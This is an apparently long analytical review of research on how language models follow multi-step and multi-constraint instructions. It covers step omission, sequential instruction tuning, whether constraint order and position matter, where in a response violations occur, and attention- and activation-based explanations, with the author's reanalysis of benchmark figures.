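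Alpaca is a public set of 52,000 instructions with responses, most of which involve a single task. When told to repeat a question and then answer it, Llama 3 8B tuned on Alpaca answered without repeating in 42 cases and repeated without answering in 6. Llama 2 13B Chat answered without repeating in 47 cases and never repeated without answering. When these models did only one step, it was usually the second, contrary to the common claim that models do the first part of a prompt and drop the rest. Mistral 7B tuned on Alpaca did only the first step slightly more often than only the second.

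The models may have done whichever step most resembled their training. Alpaca's examples mainly show responses to requests, and few copy the request out first. Tuning on Alpaca raised Llama's answering rate from 20% to 69% and lowered its repetition rate from 41% to 33%. Mistral's rates moved in the same directions. But a model trained to be helpful might also skip the repetition because it is of little use to most readers. The prompt always put the repetition first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of step from the effect of its position. Asking for the answer before the repetition would help separate them.

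A more useful first step was also often skipped. Hu and colleagues told Llama 3 8B, tuned on Alpaca, to translate a passage and question into English and then answer the question. The model attempted both steps in only 5% of cases but answered correctly in 38%, so at least 33% of its responses gave the right answer without a recognisable translation.

The extra step can also make answers less accurate. Mistral 7B tuned on Alpaca answered 61% of the common-sense questions correctly when asked directly, but only 20% when told to repeat each question first.

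### Training on sequences of tasks

Hu and colleagues attributed these omissions to training data in which each example contains one task. Their remedy, sequential instruction tuning, trains a model on prompts with several related tasks and responses that complete them all. To produce such prompts automatically, they gave existing instructions to Llama 3 70B Instruct, which chose one of four actions:

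- Decompose: split the instruction into two tasks.
- Prefix: add a task before it.
- Suffix: add a task after it.
- Hold: leave it unchanged.

For example, a suffix turns a request to describe an atom's structure into a request to describe that structure and explain how it determines the atom's chemical properties. The same model then wrote a response to the new prompt. The researchers ran this procedure twice over the whole dataset. With Alpaca, the model added a prefix to about half of the instructions in the first round and left 63% unchanged in the second.

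The 95% in the table may be partly due to training on the test task itself, because one of the training sets put "First repeat the input, then" in front of Alpaca instructions. However, Mistral 7B trained only to paraphrase before answering still attempted both steps in 96% of prompts that asked for repetition. Training on repetition carried over to paraphrasing equally well.

Training on translation also carried over to new languages, though less evenly. The training examples used Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish. Llama 3 8B attempted both the translation and the answer in 87% of test prompts in those languages, and in 68% of prompts in six others: Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 92% and 34%, with only 9% in Hindi and 5% in Thai. A program detected translations by their overlap with a reference text, so some apparent omissions could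 be very poor translations that it missed.

Sequential examples are longer than the originals, so the gains might come simply from more training text. Hu and colleagues checked this on SeqEval, their test of open-ended prompts that each contain several tasks. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each response attempted every task. Llama 3 8B attempted them all in 83% of responses after training on Alpaca and 89% after training on the sequential version. When they cut the sequential set from 52,000 to 36,000 examples, so that its responses matched Alpaca's in total length, the figure was still 88%.

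A stricter control matched the length of individual examples. Sequential training still led 82% to 80% with data based on Alpaca, but trailed 86% to 88% with data based on FlanCoT. Extra text doesn't explain the whole gain on Alpaca, but the benefit of sequential data for general prompts is small and doesn't appear with every dataset. The large gains came on tests whose steps closely resembled those in the training data.

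The best support for the idea that single-task data cause omission comes from an experiment in which the researchers split the sequential examples back into 98,000 separate tasks with the same content. A model trained on these attempted every task in only 23% of SeqEval prompts. It still slightly outscored the model trained on plain Alpaca on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of ordinary requests (9.1 against 7.9), so it seems to have learned to do one task and stop rather than to be a poor model in general. A model trained on the same tasks presented as a conversation, with one request per turn, attempted every task in 57% of SeqEval prompts.

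But plain Alpaca also consists mostly of single tasks, and the model trained on it reached 83%, so single-task data can cause omission but doesn't always. Perhaps the original examples taught the model to cover everything in a prompt, because many of their requests call for several points, while the split examples taught it to respond to fragments. Llama 3 70B Instruct also rewrote the Alpaca responses for this comparison and may have made them more complete.

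### Checking a sequence by its last step

Repeating and answering are separate tasks, so a model can do one without the other. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *The SIFo Benchmark*, built prompts whose steps do depend on each other. One reason was a preliminary test in which the order of unrelated constraints affected compliance. SIFo has 800 samples of two to six steps, divided equally among four tasks:

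- Text modification: insert, replace or delete words in a passage, always working on the latest version.
- Question answering: answer a question about a passage, then revise the passage to fit a different answer.
- Mathematics: solve a school word problem as a series of smaller problems.
- Security rules: carry out only the commands that come with a valid password or permission, both of which earlier commands can change.

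A sample counts as a success if the answer to the last instruction is correct:

| Model | Text modification | Question answering | Mathematics | Security rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.5% | 37.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.0% | 43.5% | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 18.0% | 39.0% | 87.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 6.0% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 61.0% | 34.5% |

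The models also had to give an answer after every step, and every model's accuracy fell with each step. Even GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were clearly worse at the second step than at the first. Accuracy dropped sharply for most of the open models on tasks where they had started well.

Error propagation would cause this kind of decline even if later steps were no harder than earlier ones. A rough check is to find the constant success rate per step that would produce GPT-4's final scores, then calculate how many steps it should complete before its first error. In mathematics, this rate predicts 3.8 steps, and Chen and colleagues measured 3.7. For security rules, it predicts 3.4, and they measured 3.6. Propagation alone therefore accounts for most of the decline in both tasks. In text modification, the rate predicts 2.4 steps, but they measured only 1.8. Either GPT-4's errors came earlier than a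 constant rate predicts, or it reached some correct final answers despite earlier mistakes.

Correct final answers sometimes followed earlier mistakes. In text modification, Llama 3 70B passed the last step in 18% of samples but completed only 0.40 steps on average before its first error. Every sample has at least three steps, so at most about 13% of samples (0.40/3) can have been correct at every step. The model had therefore failed an earlier step in at least a quarter of the samples where it passed the last one.

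In one of the benchmark's prompts, for example, the model must insert the word "Axis" before every "iTunes" and then delete every "Axis". A model that skipped both steps would still produce the right text, so checking only the last step would count the two omissions as full compliance.

When the final answer is wrong, the model may have failed the last step, or performed it correctly on a text that was already wrong. Checking every step locates the first error, but later verdicts are hard to interpret because the reference answers assume that the earlier steps were correct. Giving the model a correct version of the text before each step would measure its skill at that step separately.

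Even the first error can come from another part of the prompt. Llama 3 70B was told in the first step to delete the word "the", but it also deleted "film", probably because it mixed up that instruction with the next one, which was about the word "Film".

### Chains, conditions and nested instructions

Real prompts also contain conditions. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) present ComplexBench, a benchmark of 1,150 instructions sorted by structure. The "And" category contains ordinary lists of constraints. A chain asks for tasks in order, such as giving the year the Mona Lisa was painted, then its background, then its impact. A selection asks for different things depending on a condition, such as a description in English if a painting contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. Nested instructions put one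 structure inside another.

Fifteen models answered the prompts, and GPT-4 had the best overall score. It met these shares of the requirements:

| Structure | One level | Two levels | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 88.1% | – | – |
| Chain | 78.7% | 75.9% | – |
| Selection | 81.5% | 77.2% | 69.4% |
| Selection and chain | – | 80.2% | 62.6% |

The scoring method lowers scores on chains of tasks, because a response that fails any requirement of one task automatically fails every requirement of the next. For example, a response that gave the wrong year for the Mona Lisa would also get no credit for a good account of the painting's background, which doesn't depend on the year.

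This rule could produce the whole gap between chains and ordinary lists. Suppose a chain has two tasks with two requirements each, and GPT-4 meets each requirement 88.1% of the time, as it does in ordinary lists. It then scores 88.1% on the first task. A requirement in the second task counts only if both requirements in the first task are also met, so GPT-4 scores 0.881³, or 68.4%, on the second. The average is 78.2%, close to the 78.7% that GPT-4 achieved on simple chains. ComplexBench is therefore weak evidence that chains are harder to follow. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, avoids this problem by scoring every step even after an earlier one fails.

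The evidence on conditional instructions is stronger. A model can follow the right branch by luck, so Wen and colleagues grouped prompts that had the same branches but different inputs, and required a model to get the whole group right. With nested conditions, GPT-4 got only 14.9% of groups right. When the parts of an instruction were given in separate turns, the overall score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model tested this way, fell from 68.2% to 65.2%.

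More recent work trains models on these structures directly. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LsrIF*, used reinforcement learning with rewards that depend on the structure of the instruction. For a conditional instruction, only the branch that applies counts. For a sequence, each earlier failure reduces the reward for later steps. If *aⱼ* is the score for step *j*, *fⱼ* is the number of failed steps before it, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, the reward for *m* steps is:

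$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda^{f_j}a_j$$

With *λ* at 0.5, a response that fails only the first of three steps scores 0.33, while a response that fails only the last step scores 0.67. A plain average would give both 0.67.

On ComplexBench, this training raised Qwen2.5 1.5B from 45.9 to 52.4, but the stronger Qwen3 8B only from 78.5 to 79.2. GPT-4o, a widely used commercial model from 2024, scored 71.6 on the same tests, lower than the small, more recent Qwen3 8B even before this training. Ren and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the structured rewards, and it scored 67.6 on IFEval, compared with 71.5 with them. But IFEval has few if any chains or branches, so this result doesn't show that the rewards make models better at following sequences.

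### Newer models on long procedures

In *LogicIF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on longer procedures with loops and nested conditions. They turned 426 computer programs into plain-English instructions, which the models had to carry out without writing code. The models also had to report counts of what happened along the way, such as how often a condition applied. A model was credited with following an instruction only if its final output and these counts were right for every test input, about seven per instruction.

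GPT-5 followed 85.0% of the instructions overall and 74.1% of the hardest third. Its final output was right for 93.4% of all the instructions, so checking only that output would have overstated its compliance by about 8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 69.7% when it reasoned before answering and 43.9% when it didn't. GPT-4o followed 20.7%. Human checkers found that about 3% of the instructions didn't fully describe the original program, which may explain a few of the failures.

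GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and its successors probably do better, because scores on this test had been rising fast. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested recent open models on much longer sequences. They gave 15 models a list of simple calculations, each using earlier results, and asked for the final value. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95.

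As in Vasileva's test, the average combines strong models with weak ones, so a constant error rate per step doesn't fit both figures. Accuracy fell by a further 24 points when calculations could use results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the most recent ones, so the distance between steps also matters.

Some of the decline comes from skipped steps. Panda and colleagues counted the numbered steps that each model wrote out. From the shortest procedures to the longest, the share of responses with too few steps rose by 13 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 20 for Kimi K2.5 and 54 for the small Qwen3 4B. These counts only roughly measure skipped steps, because a model can do a calculation without labelling it as a step. GPT-OSS 120B often gave its answer without writing out the steps.

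Other failures have less to do with following instructions. The share of responses with a readable final answer fell by 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. Models were also 35 points more accurate when a procedure used only addition or subtraction than when it used only multiplication or division, which could produce very large numbers.

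## Whether later constraints are dropped more often than earlier ones

Hu and colleagues' repeat-and-answer test was evidence against the claim that models drop the later parts of a prompt. A list of constraints on one text tests this claim better than a series of steps, because the constraints can usually be reordered without changing the task.

The claim that models drop later constraints more often combines two ideas. The first is that models are less likely to meet a constraint the later it appears in the prompt. The second is that models break constraints more often as their responses get longer. Either could be true without the other. For example, a model could use a banned letter in its opening sentence even though the ban came first in the prompt, or obey a ban that came last in the prompt until the final paragraph of its response.

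### How to test for a position effect

To test whether position matters, researchers give a model the same constraints in different orders and compare each constraint's pass rate across positions. Without this control, if a benchmark always put the length limit last, late constraints would fail more often even if position had no effect, because models often miss length limits wherever they appear. Long lists have too many orders to test them all, but random shuffling spreads the difficult constraints roughly evenly across positions.

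The number of constraints can also distort the comparison. Only long lists have a fifteenth constraint, and models meet a smaller share of the constraints in long lists. A fair comparison between the first and fifteenth positions therefore uses lists of equal length.

### Early bias in long lists of required words

IFScale, which requires models to include 10 to 500 listed words, largely avoids confusing the effect of a constraint's position with that of its difficulty, because all its constraints are of one kind and a program samples the words. Jaroslawicz and colleagues split each list into thirds and divided the error rate in the last third by the error rate in the first. A ratio above 1 means models missed later words more often.

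The shortest lists showed almost no bias. For nearly all of the 20 models, the ratio peaked for lists of around 150 to 200 words, and above 300 words it mostly settled between 1.0 and 1.5. Jaroslawicz and colleagues conclude that models favour early instructions when they begin to struggle, and fail more evenly across the list when they have far too many instructions to follow.

There is good evidence that models favor early words, but weaker evidence that this bias fades as lists get longer, because the ratio of late to early errors shrinks as errors become common. A model that misses 2% of early words and 4% of late ones has a ratio of 2 and a gap of 2 percentage points. If it misses 50% and 65%, the ratio is only 1.3, but the gap is 15 points. The gap could therefore be larger for very long lists, even though their ratios are low. For the shortest lists, five runs with ten words each give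 only about 17 words per third of the list, too few to detect a modest bias.

These results date from 2025. In Arize's 2026 rerun, newer models included all 500 words, so position made no difference at that length.

### Putting hard constraints first

Position can also matter in much shorter lists. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) combined 200 tasks with ten sets of seven constraints and arranged each set in 12 orders, producing 24,000 prompts. The constraints and verifiers came from IFEval.

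The team ranked the types of constraint by how often models failed them, then measured how close each order was to running from hardest to easiest. Their measure, the Constraint Difficulty Distribution Index (CDDI), looks at every pair of constraints in a prompt. If *C* is the number of pairs with the harder constraint first, *D* is the number with the easier one first, and *n* is the number of constraints, then:

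$$\text{CDDI} = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs, so the index is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest.

The tenant's prompt gave a length limit, then the meeting date, then the closing phone number. If the length limit is the hardest constraint and the date the easiest, two pairs have the harder constraint first (length limit before date, and length limit before phone number) and one has the easier first (date before phone number). The index is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The order phone number, length limit, date also scores 0.33, although the length limit is now second. The index describes the order as a whole and doesn't determine the position of any one constraint.

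Most of the six models did better when harder constraints came first. Llama 3 8B had one of the larger gains, of about 8 percentage points:

| Type of constraint, hardest to easiest | Easiest first | Hardest first | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% | +2.5 |
| Language of the response | 28.2% | 67.1% | +38.9 |
| No commas | 23.3% | 53.1% | +29.8 |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% | +6.9 |
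| Keywords | 68.6% | 77.2% | +8.6 |
| Upper or lower case | 49.6% | 59.2% | +9.6 |
| Opening or closing text | 62.9% | 57.4% | −5.5 |
| Postscripts and placeholders | 81.2% | 74.6% | −6.6 |
| All constraints | 53.3% | 61.0% | +7.7 |

The results at the top and bottom of the table are consistent with a bias toward earlier constraints. The three hardest constraint types did better when they were moved to the front, and the two easiest did worse when they were moved to the back.

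The published percentages imply that two rules, the language rule and the comma ban, produced nearly two thirds of the overall gain, although they made up only a seventh of the constraints. Without them, the per-constraint rate would have risen by about 3 points instead of 8. The joint rate stayed very low in either order, at 2.0% with the easiest constraints first and 3.5% with the hardest first.

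The results in the middle of the table are harder to explain. Keyword and letter-case constraints rank among the easier types, so they should come fairly late when the hardest constraints come first, but compliance with them improved too. Either order affects compliance in some way other than by placing a constraint early, or the difficulty ranking doesn't fit this model. Llama 3 8B met the letter-case constraints less often than the keyword constraints, although letter case is ranked as easier.

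When Zeng and colleagues gave the constraints one per turn instead, later constraints were followed more often. Llama 3 8B's final response met 87% of the postscript and placeholder rules when the easiest types came last, but 17% when they came first. Hardest-first was still the best order overall, at 71% against 44%, because compliance with most of the easier types fell sharply when they came early. Vasileva's preprint cites *Order Matters* for an effect of up to 25%, but that figure comes from these multi-turn tests, not from single prompts.

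### Opposite biases in different models

Models may also differ in whether they follow early or late constraints more often. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. Each prompt had one to 20 constraints from a set of 21, such as short paragraphs, a given tone or no unsupported claims. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models met early constraints more often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral met late ones more often.

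However, the study's measure mixes the effect of position with that of list length. It calculates the rate for each position from every prompt with at least that many constraints, so the rate for the first position covers all prompts, while the rate for the twentieth covers only those with 20 constraints. Suppose position has no effect, and a model meets 95% of constraints in a list of one, with the rate falling by one percentage point for each added constraint, to 76% in a list of 20. The rate would then be 85.5% for the first position, the average over all list lengths, and 76% for the twentieth, so the model would appear to favour early constraints even though position had no effect.

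This problem most weakens the evidence for early bias in Qwen3 and DeepSeek, whose compliance dropped especially sharply in lists of more than 15 constraints. It makes the late bias in Claude, Gemini and Mixtral more convincing, since a falling rate in longer lists would have pushed their results toward early bias.

Differences in difficulty between constraints may have added some noise. Purpura and colleagues balanced how often each constraint appeared at each list length, but could only roughly balance its position. DeepSeek-R1 8B followed the constraint to organise the text into dashed lists 7% of the time, and always followed the one not to contradict itself. If the dashed-list constraint made up 10% of the constraints at one position and 5% at another, with easy constraints making up the difference, the compliance rates at the two positions would differ by nearly 5 points for that reason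 alone.

The averages also become less reliable towards the end of the list. Claude and Gemini did very well on the nineteenth constraint and abruptly worse on the twentieth, but this drop may be partly chance, because only about 200 responses per model have a twentieth constraint.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026), a newer study, found evidence of a bias toward earlier rules in one older model, GPT-4o mini. The study estimates the effect of a rule's position separately from the effect of the number of rules. GPT-4o mini followed the last rules in a list worst, even though they were closest to the text it had to work on. The study also cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured early keywords while some other models favoured late ones.

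When two constraints contradict each other, models sometimes favor the later one. In *ConInstruct* (2025), models were more likely to follow an added, conflicting constraint if it came after the original than if it came before. A reader might also take the later of two contradictory requests as a correction, so this doesn't show that the models lost track of the earlier one. The pattern didn't hold in *Harness-IF* (2026), which tested nine older models as coding agents. The user's instructions came last but only tied for priority with the system prompt and the project files.

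### Shuffled prompts without a consistent pattern

Before building SIFo, Chen and colleagues ran a small test of constraint order. They wrote 20 prompts with six constraints each and gave every prompt to three small models with the constraints in all 720 possible orders. Each constraint appeared in each position 120 times, so its difficulty couldn't be mistaken for an effect of its position.

The order of constraints affected compliance, but no position was best for all three models. Even within one model, the best position depended on whether a constraint affected a short, medium or long stretch of text. The test used only 20 prompts, and each of the three groups had only 40 constraints, so some of these patterns may reflect the particular constraints chosen. Still, the results count against a general rule that models drop later constraints.

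Vasileva had far more prompts and also shuffled the constraints in each. For each list length from 2 to 12, the preprint reports the correlation between a constraint's position and whether it passed. The correlations averaged only 0.029 in absolute value, and their direction varied. Early constraints did better in prompts with 5 or 10 constraints, while late ones did better in prompts with 3 or 11.

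The individual correlations are less negligible than they look. The largest, −0.073, was for prompts with five constraints. About half of those constraints passed, so the correlation corresponds to a drop in pass rate of roughly 10 percentage points from the first position to the fifth, if the decline is even. The correlation of +0.046 for prompts with three constraints corresponds to a rise of about 5 points.

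These reversals are probably partly due to chance. All 15 models answered the same prompts, so if easier constraints happened to come early in the five-constraint prompts, most models would seem to follow constraints better when they come early. Five of the 11 correlations were statistically significant, but a test that treats every model's answer as independent evidence would make such chance effects look significant too.

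A correlation near zero can also hide real effects. If some models favour early constraints and others favour late ones, the effects cancel out when the results are pooled. A model that does best on the first and last constraints and worst on the middle ones can also produce a correlation near zero, because the correlation detects only a steady rise or fall. The preprint gives no breakdown by model, so its results are compatible with the opposite biases that Purpura and colleagues report.

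### How far the results can be reconciled

Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. Llama models favoured early constraints in Purpura and colleagues' test and mostly did in *Order Matters* too. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured late constraints in Purpura and colleagues' test, and both were also tested in IFScale, where nearly all models favoured early words. If both results are right, the bias can't be a fixed trait of each model.

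The bias may depend on how the number of constraints compares with what a model can handle. In IFScale, it was strongest where models began to struggle, and a weaker model would reach that point with fewer constraints. *Order Matters* offers some support, because Llama 3 8B showed a clear preference for hard constraints first at seven constraints, while the larger Llama 3 70B showed one only at nine. Vasileva's models also struggled at eight constraints, meeting about 41% of them, but showed no consistent bias. Separate results for each model would show whether this is a real exception or an effect of pooling.

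Prompt length is another possible cause, but these tests can't isolate it because adding constraints also lengthens the prompt and puts more text between the first constraint and the response. Researchers could test the effect of length separately by keeping the constraints the same and adding neutral text between them.

The size of an order bias may also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 on conflicting documents and found that its preference for earlier ones varied about fivefold with the wording of the template. Constraints may behave differently, but if their order effects are similarly sensitive to wording, two careful studies of the same model could report very different results.

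These findings do not explain why some models would favour late constraints. Purpura and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a mixture-of-experts design, in which only parts of the network process each token. Mixtral has this design, but they could not check whether Claude and Gemini do. Without a better explanation, developers have no general rule for where to put an important constraint and would do better to test several orders on the model they are using.

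### Where in the response violations occur

Longer responses give a model more chances to break a constraint, even if the chance of a violation at each word stays the same. If each word has a 0.1% chance of breaking a ban, about 10% of 100-word responses will break it, compared with 63% of 1,000-word responses. To show that models get worse as they write, researchers would have to find more violations per word late in a response than early in it. This test only works for constraints that apply throughout, such as a forbidden letter, because there is no single place in a response where a model breaks an exact word count.

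Vasileva recorded where models first used a forbidden letter, excluding refusals and cases where a model merely restated the rule. In 70.6% of the 4,022 failures, the first violation came in the first fifth of the response, and the median first violation came 7.8% of the way through. Vasileva concludes that models use the letter almost immediately or not at all.

This is evidence against the idea that models usually obey the ban for most of a response and then forget it. But it doesn't show that violations are more frequent at the start, because the preprint's figures cover only the first violation in each response. A model that ignores the ban completely will also break it early. If violations occur at a steady average rate of *λ* per response, the share of failed responses with a first violation in the first fifth is:

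$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda/5}}{1 - e^{-\lambda}}$$

At six violations per response, this gives 70%, almost exactly the figure in the preprint. Six violations is plausible if the ban has little effect on the model's output, since a letter that makes up 4% of ordinary English text would appear about ten times in 50 words.

The same argument may explain much of the difference between models. The median first violation came 1% of the way through for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus, 13% for Llama 3.1 405B, 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44% for GPT-5.4 Pro. A model that breaks the ban many times will have its first violation early, but a single violation could fall anywhere, giving a median near 50%. Some of DeepSeek's very early violations may also come from reasoning that the verifiers scored, since the model left out the answer tags in 27% of responses.

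If models made errors more often later in a response, those that make only one error should have medians above 50%. None of the 14 models with enough failures to analyse did, but the two that came closest, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, had only 50 and 34 failures. Counting every forbidden letter per unit of text in each part of the response would give a much clearer answer.

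## Whether models understand the constraints they break

A model that uses a banned letter in its first sentence may have misread the ban, or it may have read it correctly and used the letter anyway. The response looks the same in both cases, but a clearer instruction would probably help only in the first.

### Four causes of one violation

The tenant's email came to 134 words, although the limit was 120. Any of these could explain it:

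- The model misread the limit, for instance by treating 120 words as a rough target.
- The limit dropped out of the model's attention and had little influence by the time it wrote the email.
- The model understood the limit but lacked the skill to count its own words.
- Another aim outweighed the limit, such as giving a full account of the boiler fault.

If a model has misread a constraint, rewording it should fix the problem. Researchers can also look for misreadings by scoring whether an answer is the right kind separately from whether it is correct, as *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) does with a measure called instructional accuracy. If a prompt asks for the French word for "dog" and the model gives the French word for "cat", the answer is wrong but of the right kind, so the model probably understood the request. This measure catches only gross misreadings, because a 134-word email is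 still the right kind of answer even if it breaks a word limit.

Sometimes a response shows that the model didn't misread the constraint it broke. In 46 of Claude 4.7 Opus's 146 failures on the forbidden-letter constraint in CSE, the model broke the rule by restating it, in phrases like "no letter k", which shows that it had identified the right letter.

Lack of skill is easiest to see when a prompt has only one constraint. Grok 4.1 never hit an exact character count in CSE, even when that was the only constraint. A lack of skill is a more likely explanation than the model misreading such a simple request every time.

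Researchers can test whether a competing aim caused a failure by removing that aim and checking whether compliance recovers. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the steps to document something in SAP, a business software package, and tells the model not to use the word "step". The model's guide includes the phrase "By following these steps". If the same model avoids the word when writing about the weather, the topic probably caused the failure.

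Habits from training can also compete with an instruction. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of instructions that go against such habits. For example, a request for code without comments might go against the habits of a model trained on well-commented code.

Loss of attention is harder to isolate. Rewording, repeating or moving a constraint may change how much attention it gets, but it also changes other things. A cleaner test keeps the prompt fixed and changes the attention inside the model.

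### What CSE's closeness scores measure

Vasileva's preprint treats partial success as evidence of understanding. Besides a pass or fail, each CSE verifier returns a closeness score between 0 and 1. A response of 48 words for a target of exactly 50 fails but scores 0.96. For each type of constraint, the preprint subtracts the pass rate *p* from the average closeness score *s̄*:

$$\Delta = \bar{s} - p$$

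Vasileva calls this difference the comprehension-maintenance gap, and reads a high closeness score as evidence that the model understood the constraint and a low pass rate as evidence that it failed to keep to it throughout the response. Constraints with larger gaps tend to decline faster as prompts get longer (the correlation between gap and slope is −0.584, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.767 to −0.302). The gap is 50 points for a ban on repeating any word and 0.2 points for a description of a scene in JSON.

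However, a response can score well without any attempt to comply. Most words in an ordinary 50-word paragraph appear only once, so it would come fairly close to satisfying a ban on repeated words by accident. The forbidden-letter constraint is the clearest example. Models passed it about 51% of the time, and the gap between the average closeness score and the pass rate is 48.6 points, so the average closeness score must be above 99%. If the score is the share of characters that aren't the banned letter, a text that ignored a ban on a letter making up 4% of English would score 0.96, the same as a 48-word response to a request for 50 words.

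Vasileva tried and then dropped a constraint with the same problem, which required short and long words to alternate. In a pilot test, three models never passed it, even when only three quarters of the words had to fit. Their average closeness in that easier version was 54%. Vasileva estimates that words of two to five letters make up about 65% of English vocabulary. If those count as short, a text written without regard to the rule would fit it at about half of its positions, so 54% is hardly evidence that the models understood the rule.

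Yes/no constraints have the opposite problem, because they can't register a near-miss. The verifier for the JSON scene fails a response if any object or relation is missing, so the gap stays close to zero however well the model understood the request. The preprint calls such constraints immune to added load, but the JSON scene passed 93% of the time on its own and 68% on average across prompts of all lengths.

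The gap also depends directly on how often models fail. If every passing response scores 1 and failing responses score *c* on average, then *s̄* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*, and therefore:

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,c$$

The pass rate here is an average over all prompt lengths, so a constraint whose pass rate falls quickly as prompts get longer has more failures and, other things being equal, a larger gap. Suppose two constraints each have a 95% pass rate when given alone, and failing responses to both score 0.5. If the first averages 80% over all lengths and the second 60%, their gaps are 10 and 20 points, even though models come equally close to meeting both when they fail.

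Dividing each gap by the failure rate removes this effect and leaves *c*. The preprint's figures for 33 of the 36 constraints give a rank correlation of −0.59 between the gap and the slope, almost the same as the published value, but only about −0.1 between *c* and the slope. How close models come when they fail is therefore a poor predictor of how fast compliance falls. The published correlation seems to come mostly from the failure rate, and the preprint reports a correlation of nearly the same strength, 0.566, for a constraint's baseline difficulty.

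A fairer test would measure closeness on prompts with a single constraint and compare it with the closeness of texts on the same topics written without the constraint. If that difference predicted the later decline, it would support the view that models understand the constraints but don't keep following them.

### Attention to constraints

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Zeng and colleagues, whose *Order Matters* found that most models did better with hard constraints first, looked for an explanation in how strongly each constraint influenced the response. They defined the importance of a prompt token *x* for a response token *y* as the drop in the probability of *y* when *x* is removed from the preceding text *Z*:

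$$I_{x,y} = p(y \mid Z) - p(y \mid Z \text{ without } x)$$

To save computation, they estimated this drop from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. They then added up the importance of a constraint's tokens and averaged the sum over the response. They call the result attention, but it measures influence on the output, not the attention mechanism's weights.

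In Llama 3 8B, the only model examined this way, constraints had the most total importance when the hardest came first. Each type of constraint also had its highest importance in this order, except rules about opening or closing text and rules about postscripts and placeholders. Those were the two types that the model followed less often in this order. With constraints in a mixed order, importance was similar at every position.

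The match is close, but it doesn't show that attention causes compliance. Zeng and colleagues calculated importance from responses that the model had already written. If a prompt asks for a response in Hindi, removing the word "Hindi" makes a Hindi response much less likely but barely changes the likelihood of an English one. Compliance would therefore raise a constraint's measured importance, whatever caused the model to comply.

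Researchers can test whether attention affects compliance by changing the attention while keeping the prompt the same. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) lets users mark the part of a prompt that matters most, then raises the model's attention to that part during generation. This improves compliance, which is much better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be.

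*Attend to the Active* (Lv, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to prompts with several separate tasks. While a model is writing the tenant's summary, for example, the instructions for the email are dormant. Lv and colleagues argue that dormant tasks still draw attention and interfere with the active one. Their method redirects attention to the active task at each point in the response, without further training. Vasileva's preprint reports that performance in Lv and colleagues' study fell from 60% to 48% as the number of tasks grew, and that the method recovered 6 to 10 points.

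This remedy doesn't transfer directly to a list of constraints on one text. A word limit, a banned letter and a required tone all apply to every sentence, so the model can't safely ignore any of them.

Even a successful intervention does not establish what caused the original failure. If the model in the SAP example had kept track of the ban on "step" but the topic had a stronger influence on its output, extra attention to the ban might still make it comply, and the failure would wrongly look like a lapse of attention. Researchers would also need to know whether the constraint had received unusually little attention in the responses that failed.

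Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, warn that too much emphasis on an instruction makes a model less accurate at the task and its writing worse. Their method amplifies the model's stored representations of the instruction, but reduces the amplification when it would make the next word implausible.

### Predicting compliance from activations

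Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. If they differ between responses that will comply and responses that won't, the model has some information about the outcome in advance. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) tested for this difference in small models from 2023 and 2024.

They first collected responses to simple tasks with an added instruction and used programs to check whether each response complied. Next, they recorded the model's activations at chosen points in the text. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to separate successes from failures. Finally, they tested the probe on prompts it hadn't seen.

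On new tasks with familiar types of instruction, the probe worked well from the first token of the response, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. On new types of instruction, the probe was close to chance.

The second result weakens the case for a general internal representation of compliance. A probe trained on keyword rules may pick up features that make those rules easy or hard to follow but are unrelated to length limits. Heo and colleagues also found that the probe's direction was more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. This fits misreading or lost attention better than lack of skill, because rewording a request for 50 words doesn't make 50 words easier to count.

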